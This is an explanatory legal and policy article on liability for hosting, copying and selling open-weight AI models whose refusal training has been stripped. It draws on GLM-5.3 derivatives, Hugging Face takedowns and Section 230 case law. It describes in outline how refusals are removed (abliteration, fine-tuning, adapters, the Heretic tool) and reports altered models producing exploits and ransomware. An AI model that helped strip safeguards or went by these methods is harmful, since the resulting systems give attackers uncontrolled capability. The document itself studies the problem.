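# Legal liability for hosting or distributing AI model weights whose safety training has been removed

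## What de-aligned weights are and who distributes them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets the public download its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most developers train these models to refuse harmful requests before publishing them. Anyone who has the file can undo that training and put the altered model online, and more than a thousand accounts have done so. If someone then uses the altered model to write malware, plan an attack or make sexual images of a real person, legal liability for the upload might fall on whoever altered the file, whoever copied it, the site that stores it, a company that charges for it, or the developer of the original. The relevant law is spread across criminal codes, civil suits and regulators' rules in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and some of it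 long predates downloadable language models.

### How a model loses its refusals

A large language model has billions of weights. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report that WYSU carried in May, likens them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets their values. The model first goes through a long stage of learning to predict text. People then compare or mark its answers, and further training adjusts the weights to favour the kinds of answers they prefer. This later stage also teaches the model to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb, but imperfectly. Commercial chatbots still answer some dangerous questions and refuse some harmless ones.

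A model's learned refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, with no separate protection. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can also filter requests, watch for abuse and shut accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this with a downloaded copy, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people can use and modify without the developer's oversight.

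People remove refusals in several ways. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress the internal signal that produces a refusal, and needs no retraining. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples in which it complies. Merging blends the weights of a de-aligned model with those of another, usually to gain a skill the other has. A producer (the person who removes the safeguards and publishes the result) can also release an adapter without the model itself. An adapter is a small file that changes how the original weights behave when a user loads the two together.

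*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using 2024 technology. Heretic, a free program released in late 2025, automates abliteration, and NPR reports that it can finish in a few minutes.

De-aligned weights differ from a jailbreak, in which a user gets forbidden answers from an unaltered model with a cleverly worded prompt. A provider can often patch its model against a jailbreak, but the change in de-aligned weights is part of the file, so everyone who downloads the file gets it.

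Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the modified models complied at least in part with 80.0% of the prompts, so they still refused one in five, while the unmodified models complied with 19.2%. GPT-5 judged the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj's own verdicts almost every time. The harm a modified model can do depends more on the ability of the underlying model than on how completely its refusals are removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, recounts tests by the AI company Anthropic on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model released in August 2026. The model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in a separate set of tests it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

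A model that has only lost its refusals has no particular purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine", and different kinds of people want one. Security researchers use such models to test defences, and the police may use them to simulate attacks. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out what explosives would destroy a building. Evidence about use is anecdotal because the models run on private machines, where nobody else sees the questions.

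Unlike a model that has only had its refusals removed, an abuse-tuned model has been trained, directly or through an adapter, to produce a particular harmful output, such as nude pictures of a named woman. A court can infer its purpose from the training data and need not guess what users might do with it. Labels make this distinction less clear. A producer called dealignai describes one derivative of GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity". That description is some evidence of the producer's intent, but it does not establish that the weights differ from those of any other model with its refusals removed.

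### One model's route to its users

The Chinese lab Z.ai is the base developer of both GLM-5.3 and its smaller sibling, GLM-5.3-Flash. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the larger model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. But it released Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter a work and publish the altered version, so Z.ai would struggle to object on copyright grounds to the altered versions that followed.

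The producer, dealignai (2026), then published a model card (the page describing an upload), *GLM 5.3 CRACK Uncensored FP8*, advertising a version of Flash with its guardrails removed "at the weight level". On 28 August, it announced corrected files on the card and asked users to download again. The card also gives the address of a mirror, so dealignai kept a second copy from the start.

The account darask0 then redistributed dealignai's version as *GLM 5.3 Flash UNCENSORED GGUF*, compressed to about 120 gigabytes in a format that suits programs for running models at home. This kind of compression, called quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. The redistributor removes no safeguards, but compression does alter the file slightly. FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, hosts the model card of another abliterated Flash, which a different producer compressed from 306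 to 177 gibibytes. The original Flash refused about 90% of harmful test prompts and the abliterated version 9 to 12%, but compression raised the rate to 17%.

Both dealignai and darask0 published through Hugging Face, the largest model hub. A hub stores the file and serves it to anyone who requests it, without changing the weights. It also displays information about them. For example, darask0's page lists the model's origins, from Z.ai through dealignai, and shows 473 downloads in the past month. Many users never visit a hub's pages and instead install a program such as Ollama, which downloads models by name from its own registry, a catalogue of files ready to run.

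A vendor can also give customers access to a de-aligned model without distributing its weights. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) describes Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto that launched a version of the larger GLM-5.3 without its usual refusals on 31 August, 17 days after Z.ai announced its delay. The company says its models still will not write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. A vendor that runs the model on its own machines can enforce such limits with filters and cut off customers, so it regains much of the control that the base developer gave up.

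The user comes last, and may be a person typing questions or a programmer who builds the model into an application for others.

### How many there are, and why they stay online

In May 2026 NPR found over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 for July, but that count also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the two figures can't be compared to measure growth over the summer. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 repositories (project folders on the site) by September 2025, about as many downloads as one popular Qwen model had on its own. Download counts are harder to interpret than model counts, partly because one person may download the same file many times.

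*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, September 2026), a study by the company 10a Labs, is the most detailed account of who makes these models and who copies them. The researchers searched Hugging Face by keyword, reviewed everything 15 known producers had published, and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, they found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or 2.4 copies per original. They also found 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets.

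The people who make these models and the people who copy them are largely separate groups. The study identified at least 1,055 producers, of whom 61% had published a single model and only 24% also redistributed. Heretic brought in more producers, and monthly output rose from about 89 original models before its release to about 338 after. Copying is far more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies, and one of them, mradermacher, made 36%, partly in response to requests that users post on a public page. 10a Labs saw no sign that producers and redistributors coordinate, since redistributors can copy models that producers have already made public.

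The same study found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious: tools for hacking or fraud, malware generators, and services that exploit the lack of safeguards. The other 75% could serve honest or harmful purposes. Most of the malware generators were ordinary programs built around ordinary de-aligned weights. Their developers made them malicious through the instructions and interface they added, which makes it harder to attribute the harm to the weights themselves.

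These numbers rely on a single pass by GPT-5. No human checked its sorting, and the team did not measure its error rate. The counts are of repositories, so they can include the same weights several times, and they exclude private servers and Chinese hubs. The overall pattern of many makers and few copiers probably still holds, since Sokhansanj independently found that five accounts had served 60.6% of the downloads. The 25% figure is less certain because it depends on how a language model classified the purpose of other people's programs.

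Because of this copying, taking down one upload seldom removes a model. If Hugging Face deletes the producer's page, compressed copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and in Ollama's registry, and none of them depends on the original. People with copies on private disks can also upload them again. Even if every copy vanished, the base developer's unaltered weights would still be available, and someone could use Heretic to recreate the altered version. Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor in the study with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its files. 10a Labs reports that further copies persist elsewhere, though it does not count them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the risks of open-weight models as a matter of mutual interest between countries, because the files spread internationally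 and are hard for any single developer to control.

Removal may still be useful. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that a determined criminal could strip the safeguards unaided, but that this is quite different from making the result available to everyone. The 10a Labs data give this some support. New applications multiplied from mid-2025, around the time that Ollama's registry matured and months before large numbers of Heretic models appeared on Hugging Face. Of the applications, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Programmers seem to use models that are easy to download. If so, a registry that dropped a popular model, or a hub that acted against two or three large redistributors, would achieve much more than one that pursued a thousand producers, even though no file would disappear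 permanently. However, the timing is only a correlation, and nobody has tested the effect of such removals.

### The legal ideas

Uploading model weights can lead to a criminal prosecution, a civil claim or regulatory action. In a prosecution, the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did something forbidden, usually with a guilty state of mind such as intention or knowledge, and the penalty may be prison. In a civil claim, the injured person sues for compensation or an order to stop, and only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Regulatory duties require certain kinds of businesses to take steps in advance, such as assessing risks or answering complaints. The regulator can act against a company that fails to do so, often without identifying a victim. A hub might therefore breach a duty to have a complaints system even if every model it hosts is lawful.

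Liability is direct when it arises from the defendant's own act and secondary when the defendant helped or encouraged someone else's. A user who writes ransomware with a de-aligned model is directly liable for the ransomware. To hold the model's producer liable as well, a prosecutor or claimant generally has to show that the producer knew enough about the wrong and contributed enough to it, which is hard when the producer and user have never communicated. But if a statute forbids supplying the tool itself, uploading it is the producer's own offence, whatever users do with it.

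Negligence is the usual civil claim when nobody intended the harm. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care, breached it, and so caused the damage. Causation is the difficult element here because the user's free decision to commit a crime comes between the upload and the injury. Courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for what another chose to do, unless the danger was obvious. Copying makes causation even harder to prove, since a victim may be unable to show which of several near-identical files the wrongdoer ran.

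Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. It is debatable whether a file of weights is a product, particularly when a hobbyist gives it away, and the answer varies by country. The developer of the base model would also argue that the model was sound when released and that a third party made it unsafe. The claimant's best reply is that everyone in the field knows how quickly the refusals can be removed, and that a safeguard anyone can remove in minutes was defectively designed from the start.

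Producers try to avoid liability with a disclaimer. The model card on FriendliAI states that users assume "full responsibility" for whatever the model generates and that its authors accept no liability for misuse. Such a disclaimer may bind the person who downloads the file, but it does not ordinarily bind a third party whom the downloader injures, and it is no defence to a criminal charge.

A host's liability depends mostly on what it knows. A hosting exemption protects a service from liability for what its users store. In the European Union, the exemption applies only if the service has no actual knowledge of illegal content or acts promptly once it does. Actual knowledge means awareness of the particular item, usually through a complaint. Constructive knowledge is a looser standard that covers what a reasonable operator would have noticed. Section 230, the American statute that bars treating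 an online service as the publisher or speaker of what others provide, has no general knowledge condition.

Redistributors also differ in how much they probably knew. According to 10a Labs, Triangle104 selected models by keywords, including ones for "uncensored", so it could hardly claim not to know what it was copying. RichardErkhov, the third-largest redistributor, had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 6% of its output was uncensored. A hub can learn from the word "abliterated" in a file's title exactly what somebody did to the weights, but not whether any law forbids it.

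## How Hugging Face decides which models to remove

Hugging Face can remove a model even if hosting it is legal. Everyone who uploads to the site accepts its content policy, and the company can enforce that policy as a matter of contract, without asking whether a court would find the upload illegal. This gives Hugging Face far more freedom to act than a prosecutor has, and it has used that freedom unevenly.

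### The content policy

Hugging Face's policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, began capturing it in May 2026 and had recorded no change by late October, so the rules in force that autumn still predated Heretic.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes two Hugging Face bans that bear on models that could help a hacker. One covers content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other covers content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Neither mentions refusals or their removal. The first depends on purpose, and a model that has only lost its refusals will help with many kinds of task, legal and illegal. The second is hard to apply to weights, because they do nothing until someone runs them and types a request. It could be read to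 cover every model that can write malware when asked, including some that nobody has altered, or only models made for that purpose.

Hugging Face's policy on sexual material is based on consent, which its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) had already described as a core value. According to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, the company prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any sexual content involving minors. This wording suits pictures better than models, because an adapter that makes nude images of a named actress contains no picture of her. The ban covers the adapter only if Hugging Face treats the tool like its output. The company has removed such adapters after journalists pointed them out, which suggests that it does. A separate clause, which matches Australia's rules, does cover output by requiring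 uploaders to try to minimise the risk that their files could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* describes a clause that lets Hugging Face act on material outside the listed categories if developments in AI create new risks. The company could probably use this clause to exclude abliterated models as a class without rewriting its policy.

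Deletion is the most severe action Hugging Face can take against a file, but it can instead disable access to the file or "unrank" it. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) records the term without a definition, though the word suggests making the file harder to find. Hugging Face can also suspend or close the uploader's account.

Uploaders can add their own restrictions. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a "Not For All Audiences" tag for violent and sexual content. Staff may ask for the tag, as no-mad did on one repository's discussion page in *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*. Visitors to a tagged page must click through a warning. ConductAtlas classes this as a disclosure tool because nothing verifies who is clicking. An uploader can also gate a model, requiring users to accept conditions before they get the files. Gating may put off casual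 visitors and leave a record of who agreed to what, but it doesn't affect what people do with the files afterwards.

Any user can report a repository, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion. A company would struggle to deny knowing about a model when a dated complaint about it is on the company's own site.

### The removal of October 2026

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had uploaded under a name describing it as abliterated "for offensive cyber". When Stokel-Walker checked in November, Audnai still had an account and still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, with the same name minus those three words. Audnai had gated this version and claimed that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. The account also advertised an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese open-weight model.

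If the three words made the difference, an uploader can comply with the policy by renaming a file. But the name cannot be the whole explanation, because other accounts kept models with very similar names. Stokel-Walker lists a DeepSeek derivative with "Cybersecurity Unleashed" in its title and a model called CyberStrike-OffSec ("OffSec" is short for offensive security). The GLM-5.3 derivative that dealignai describes as built for offensive cybersecurity also stayed up. Its makers claim to have tested it by generating working keyloggers, ransomware and brute-force attack tools, which would make it a clear case of a model that generates malicious code. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

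Perhaps Audnai's file was the only one that drew a complaint. This is a guess, but it would fit how the company has handled sexual deepfakes. Staff may also hesitate over such labels because offensive security is a lawful trade in which testers break into systems with the owner's permission. That would explain why "OffSec" stayed up, but not why "offensive cyber" was removed.

George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Kurtz had just warned a conference in Barcelona that open-weight models now give anyone near-frontier capability with no guardrails. CrowdStrike has an interest in this warning because it sells protection against attacks that such models could enable. Woodward, who sells no such protection, called the free supply of these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys", but suggested only that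 somebody talk to Hugging Face about it. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, described feeling "a bit torn". In 2024 Arditi and colleagues had discovered that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refuses a request, and abliteration grew out of that finding.

Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, replies that removing refusals does not make a model malicious. In NPR's May 2026 report, Weidmann compared AI to a search engine and said that its use by criminals follows from models being tools. Weidmann also objects to a handful of large companies deciding what is acceptable for everyone else.

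Hugging Face has itself had reason to use a model without safety restrictions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that when the company began investigating an intrusion into its systems, the guardrails on leading models blocked the malware analysis. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure without safety restrictions. A blanket ban on models that will discuss malware would deprive defenders of a useful tool.

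Still, Weidmann's argument works much better for some uploads than for others. It applies to Audnai's surviving GLM-5.3, at least judging by its name. It does little for dealignai's model, because its makers advertise its ransomware, so nobody has to infer a purpose from the missing refusals. Hugging Face could accept everything Weidmann says about tools and still remove that model under its current policy. Weidmann told NPR about work to keep Heretic available if sites like Hugging Face take down abliterated models.

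### Earlier decisions

Hugging Face first faced this problem in 2022, before it had a policy that covered it. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, further trained the open language model GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from /pol/, a message board notorious for far-right hate. Kilcher let the resulting chatbot post on the board more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan.

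Three days later the chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the public discussion under the model. He called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the features that let visitors try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. This would have kept the model from people without technical skills, but anyone else could still have downloaded it. Staff eventually blocked all access. One anonymous user protested that "a model is a tool", and Weidmann now makes much the same argument.

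GPT-4chan was easier to judge than an abliterated model. Kilcher had chosen the training data and published a video about the result, so nobody had to guess what the model would produce. It was closer to an abuse-tuned model than to one that had only lost its refusals.

Decisions about models that make sexual deepfakes should be even easier. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved the models there from another hub, Civitai. A week later, Transformer, a news site about AI, published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, which gave examples, many of them adapters with their purpose in the file name. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited the journalists to report any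 they knew of. Transformer sent a list of links. Hugging Face removed some of the models and left others, including a video model of an actress. That model was stored among pornographic ones, and its description alluded to a film released when she was 15. Hugging Face did not ban the most prolific uploaders.

Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, published in June 2026, identified one user with more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of prominent people in and around politics. The targets included sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The file names showed that the adapters were for BigLust, an image model used mainly to make pornography. Most of the accounts from the 2025 investigation still existed, although some or all of their files were gone. Hugging Face did not reply before publication.

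These cases weaken the idea that Hugging Face leaves models up because it is hard to tell which ones should be allowed. An adapter built for a pornographic image generator and named after a congresswoman is not a difficult dual-use case, since the file name shows that it makes images the policy forbids. Such files stayed online until reporters sent links, and some stayed up after that. The more likely cause is that the company does little searching of its own. If so, a clearer rule about abliterated models would change less than one might hope.

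Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face on 30 July 2026 about Spaces, the browser applications on its site. The watchdog AI Forensics had found that several of them would digitally undress a woman in a photograph. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopt, and had said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked whether the company had ever tried, what review a tool goes through before it becomes public, and how many tools the company had taken down.

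### Why a model is hard to inspect

A moderator can learn almost nothing about what a model will produce by reading its weights, whereas a reported photograph can usually be judged by looking at it.

Gorwa and Veale attribute the difficulty to a model being both a container of content and a tool. Generative models tend to memorise parts of their training data, or to reconstruct something close to them. A hub may therefore be storing copyrighted text or worse in a form that nobody can search, which may expose both the hub and the developer to legal liability. Yet rules for content, which mostly weigh free expression against public safety, do not suit a tool. A single image may distress those who see it, but someone can plug an image model into an automated system that makes and spreads such images indefinitely. A capable user can start from an ordinary general-purpose model rather than one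 built for harm.

To learn what a model does, a moderator has to run it and try prompts. This takes computing power and shows only how the model responds to the prompts chosen. Sokhansanj tested just 25 models, while Hugging Face hosts more than three million. Testing can establish that an abliterated model complies with harmful requests, but the policy is based on what somebody designed the model to do, and two models with identical scores may have had quite different purposes.

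*Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that Hugging Face's partner Protect AI automatically scans models for malicious code. The scans protect people who download a file from viruses hidden inside it, but they don't check whether the model will write a virus on request.

Inspection is more practical when the harm is specific and the model runs on the hub's own site. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype the group has since built, which automatically finds Spaces that can produce non-consensual sexual images. Running one narrow test on many Spaces is less work than figuring out everything a language model might be for.

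For most uploads, though, a hub has to rely on complaints and on the names, tags and model cards that uploaders write. A frank description therefore makes a model easier to remove, while the same weights under a bland name may never attract attention.

Hugging Face also promotes "responsible AI" licences, under which a developer gives away a model but forbids certain uses. The hub can then enforce the developer's terms instead of making its own moral judgement. Gorwa and Veale's discussion of these licences includes a case reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. GLM-5.3-Flash has a permissive MIT licence, so licence terms do not help against altered copies of it.

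Gorwa and Veale wrote that hubs were then regulating themselves in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" between laws written for platforms and laws written for AI. They wanted hubs to put more resources into moderation and to act as a careful and proportionate point for applying regulation.

### Civitai and GitHub

Civitai, a hub for image models, took a simpler approach to deepfakes. In May 2025 it announced a ban on all models of real people. 404 Media reported that payment processors had pressured it to do so. Moderators only have to establish whether a model depicts a real person, not what the uploader intended, but the rule also removes harmless models.

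Payment companies are effective because they can cut off a site's income without proving that anyone broke the law. They are also accountable to nobody for what they choose to prohibit. When Civitai banned the models, it gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed them, and volunteers organised an archive on the chat service Discord. Within about two months, the files had reappeared and become a moderation problem for Hugging Face, whose consent rules already prohibited much of what people used them for.

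GitHub has dealt for years with code that both attackers and defenders want. In its rule on malware and exploits, GitHub says that restrictions are rare and, where feasible, temporary, and that it does not aim to remove dual-use material from the site permanently. Owners can appeal, and GitHub recommends that they describe any potentially harmful content clearly in a disclaimer. By contrast, the one GLM-5.3 derivative that Hugging Face is known to have removed in October was the one whose name stated its use. If producers conclude that labelling a model openly gets it deleted, labels will become less informative, and Hugging Face has little other information by which to judge models.

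### What Nvidia's purchase would change

The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Taha, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*, 3 September 2026). The sale has not gone through, and in late October the US Justice Department was asking whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 28 October 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*). Hugging Face was therefore still an independent company when it made its October decision, and it remains the host that a regulator or claimant would pursue.

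In its announcement, Nvidia promises that the site will stay open to models from every developer and will not require Nvidia's chips. It lists safety among the things its engineers could help improve, but the announcement does not cover the content policy or models that do not refuse requests.

Owning Hugging Face would not ordinarily be enough to make Nvidia liable for what Hugging Face stores. It would give Hugging Face a parent that can easily afford more moderators and has a larger reputation to protect. It might also make some removals more delicate, because Nvidia has published more than 500 models of its own on the hub, and a developer whose model disappeared could allege that a competitor had taken it down. Hugging Face could best answer that complaint by pointing to a published rule that it applied to everyone, but it does not yet have one for de-aligned models.

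## Section 230 and an American suit against a model hub

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives a hub a defence if it deletes a model, and usually another if it leaves the model up. The first, which is less well known, protects a service that restricts, in good faith, material it considers "otherwise objectionable". A producer whose abliterated model was deleted would therefore have a weak claim against Hugging Face, and a developer who accused an Nvidia-owned hub of deleting a competitor's work would have to challenge the hub's good faith. The second defence covers material a service does not delete, so anyone who sues a hub over a de-aligned model will have to deal with it first.

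### The three-part test

No American court appears to have ruled on such a suit. The closest case involves EZ Lynk, which sells a device that plugs into a car's computer. Drivers use the company's cloud service to download software called "tunes", which outside companies write. Many are "delete tunes", which disable the manufacturer's emissions controls. The federal government sued under the Clean Air Act, and EZ Lynk replied that it merely published other people's software.

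In *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set out the test. Section 230 protects a defendant only if three conditions hold: the defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the claim rests on information that someone else provided, and the claim would treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

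A hub easily meets the first part of the Section 230 test. The statute defines an interactive computer service broadly enough to include almost any system that gives many users access to a server. Ollama's registry would qualify too.

Whether a claim treats the hub as a publisher depends on what the claimant thinks the hub should have done. A claim that it should have rejected or deleted the file treats it as a publisher. The Second Circuit noted that failing to remove content is central to publishing, and that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had applied this principle to a malicious program in Apple's App Store in *Diep v. Apple* (2024). American courts have held since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) that a service keeps its protection even after someone notifies it of the content. The word "abliterated" in a file name, or a dated complaint on Hugging Face's own site, could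 therefore defeat a European hosting exemption but not the Section 230 defence.

The remaining part has two elements: the weights must be "information", and someone other than the hub must have provided them.

### Are weights information?

No court has decided whether model weights are "information" under Section 230, so both sides would have to argue from cases about ordinary software. The Second Circuit left open whether software is information, but pointed out that two other appeals courts had treated it that way. One was the Ninth Circuit in *Diep*, an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. The other was the Third Circuit in *Green v. America Online* (2003), which protected AOL from liability for a hacker's program that a user had posted in a chatroom to disrupt other people's computers. If that program is information, model weights should be too.

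A claimant could reply that people run weights rather than read them, and that the harm comes from what the weights do when run. The statute's wording offers some support, because Congress used "software" and "tools" to define one kind of service provider but protected only "information", and courts usually assume that different words in a statute mean different things. The hub still has the better argument, because weights are no more functional than the hacker's program in *Green* and courts in New York read Section 230 broadly in favour of defendants.

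### One model, three kinds of hub

Suppose a criminal uses an abliterated model to write ransomware that locks a clinic's patient records. The clinic traces the model to a hub and sues the hub for negligence.

If the hub only stored the file, it would probably win. The clinic's real complaint is that the hub should have deleted the model, which is a complaint about publishing. Recasting it as a failure to scan uploads would not help the clinic much. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's internet law blog, describes *Amy v. Apple* (2025), in which people depicted in child abuse images argued that Apple should have searched its servers for known copies. The judge saw the same problems with their suit, including Section 230, as with an earlier one that the court had rejected.

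Now suppose the hub had featured the model on a ranked page, where the criminal found it. The result may depend on where the clinic sues. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit protected Facebook even though its algorithms had allegedly suggested Hamas content to users, and the Ninth Circuit took a similar view of recommendations in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* that year. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit allowed a suit over a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's For You page had shown to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) notes that the algorithm had used the child's demographics and online activity to choose the video.

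The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The judges reasoned that if the selection is TikTok's own speech, it is not information provided by another. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, some Ninth Circuit judges endorsed this reasoning in April 2026 in *Doe v. Meta*, a suit by two Rohingya over Facebook's algorithms, but internetcases, a law blog, reports that the court rejected the attempt to avoid Section 230.

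A list of the most downloaded models would be harder to sue over than TikTok's feed because it shows everyone the same thing, and users' downloads determine the order. The *Anderson* court suggested that TikTok might have been more like a repository if the girl had found the video by searching. A page of models chosen by staff is closer to losing protection, and if the staff wrote a paragraph recommending the model, Section 230 would not protect that paragraph in any circuit. Hugging Face is based in New York, where *Force* applies, but a claimant can generally also sue a company where it is incorporated. For many American companies this is Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit.

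In the third version, the hub runs the model on its own machines, and the criminal types the request for ransomware into the hub's page. The hub's computers produced the output, so the clinic can argue that the hub is responsible "in part" for creating it, which is enough under the statute to make the hub a provider of the content.

Two rulings by the same California judge on 24 March 2026, both about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms, show how much this could matter. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Eric Goldman's blog, compares them. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, and the judge dismissed the suit under Section 230. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had produced some of the text and images. The judge refused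 to apply Section 230 because the words were "still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers had supplied the idea.

But Meta had built the tool in *Bouck*, whereas a hub that runs an uploaded model supplies only the computing power. The hub could argue that the ransomware came from other people, through the producer's weights and the criminal's prompt. The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* sets out a similar argument for developers, who may say they only supply machinery that turns training data and a prompt into an answer. The hub's argument is stronger because it did not train the model. Even so, a judge who followed *Bouck* might well let the clinic's case go past the first stage, particularly if the hub had chosen which models to give a button.

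Charging customers to run a model could further weaken a hub's Section 230 defence. In a 2025 ruling that Goldman criticises, a federal judge in New Orleans held that Section 230 did not prevent the city from requiring Airbnb to check a listing before taking a booking. The rule applied to Airbnb as a paid booking agent, not as a publisher, and Airbnb could leave the listing up. A hub that charges for running a model likewise does more than display a file. Less than two weeks before the New Orleans ruling, a Nevada judge reached the opposite result on an ordinance that required Airbnb to monitor and deactivate listings.

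A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 can still lose. The same judge dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 because the argument that Meta had helped write the advertisements turned the case into a securities claim. Federal law did not allow the victims to bring such a claim in that form. The clinic would still have to prove negligence, including that the hub's conduct caused the loss even though a criminal chose to inflict it.

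Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, wrote in April that no party had materially raised Section 230 in a case about AI-generated text. OpenAI could have raised it when a radio host sued over a false claim by ChatGPT, but the company won on ordinary defamation law. Fortune (2025) quotes an expert who thought it telling that Character.AI had not invoked the statute either. Tran suggests that companies are avoiding a ruling that could also damage their free-speech defence. A lawsuit over sexual images of minors made with xAI's Grok may lead to such a ruling, as Miller (2026) wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*.

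### Helping producers, and faults in the hub's own design

EZ Lynk lost its protection, at least for now, because of its dealings with the makers of delete tunes. Courts ask whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The government alleged that EZ Lynk showed its system before launch to two companies that later made delete tunes, and that its support staff helped drivers who said they wanted to delete emissions controls. It also alleged that one of the companies helped run EZ Lynk's Facebook group, where hundreds of posts mentioned deleting those controls. The judges inferred that EZ Lynk had "deliberately courted" the makers. They stressed that they were only assuming the allegations were true and that evidence might refute them.

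Goldman objects that every app store works with developers to make their products compatible, so the ruling could reach far beyond emissions. This worry is fair for hubs, since Hugging Face offers free software for altering and converting models, which somebody making an abliterated model may well use. Providing a general-purpose tool should not count as contributing to the removal of refusals, any more than providing a word processor counts as contributing to libel. The hub would face a greater risk of liability if its staff had worked with a known producer of abliterated models to prepare them for release, or had asked for more of them.

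The Clean Air Act bans selling a part if one of its principal effects is to defeat emissions controls and the seller knows or should know that people will use it that way. Congress has passed no similar ban on removing a model's refusals. Even if a hub lost its Section 230 defence, the claimant would therefore have a harder case to prove than the one against EZ Lynk.

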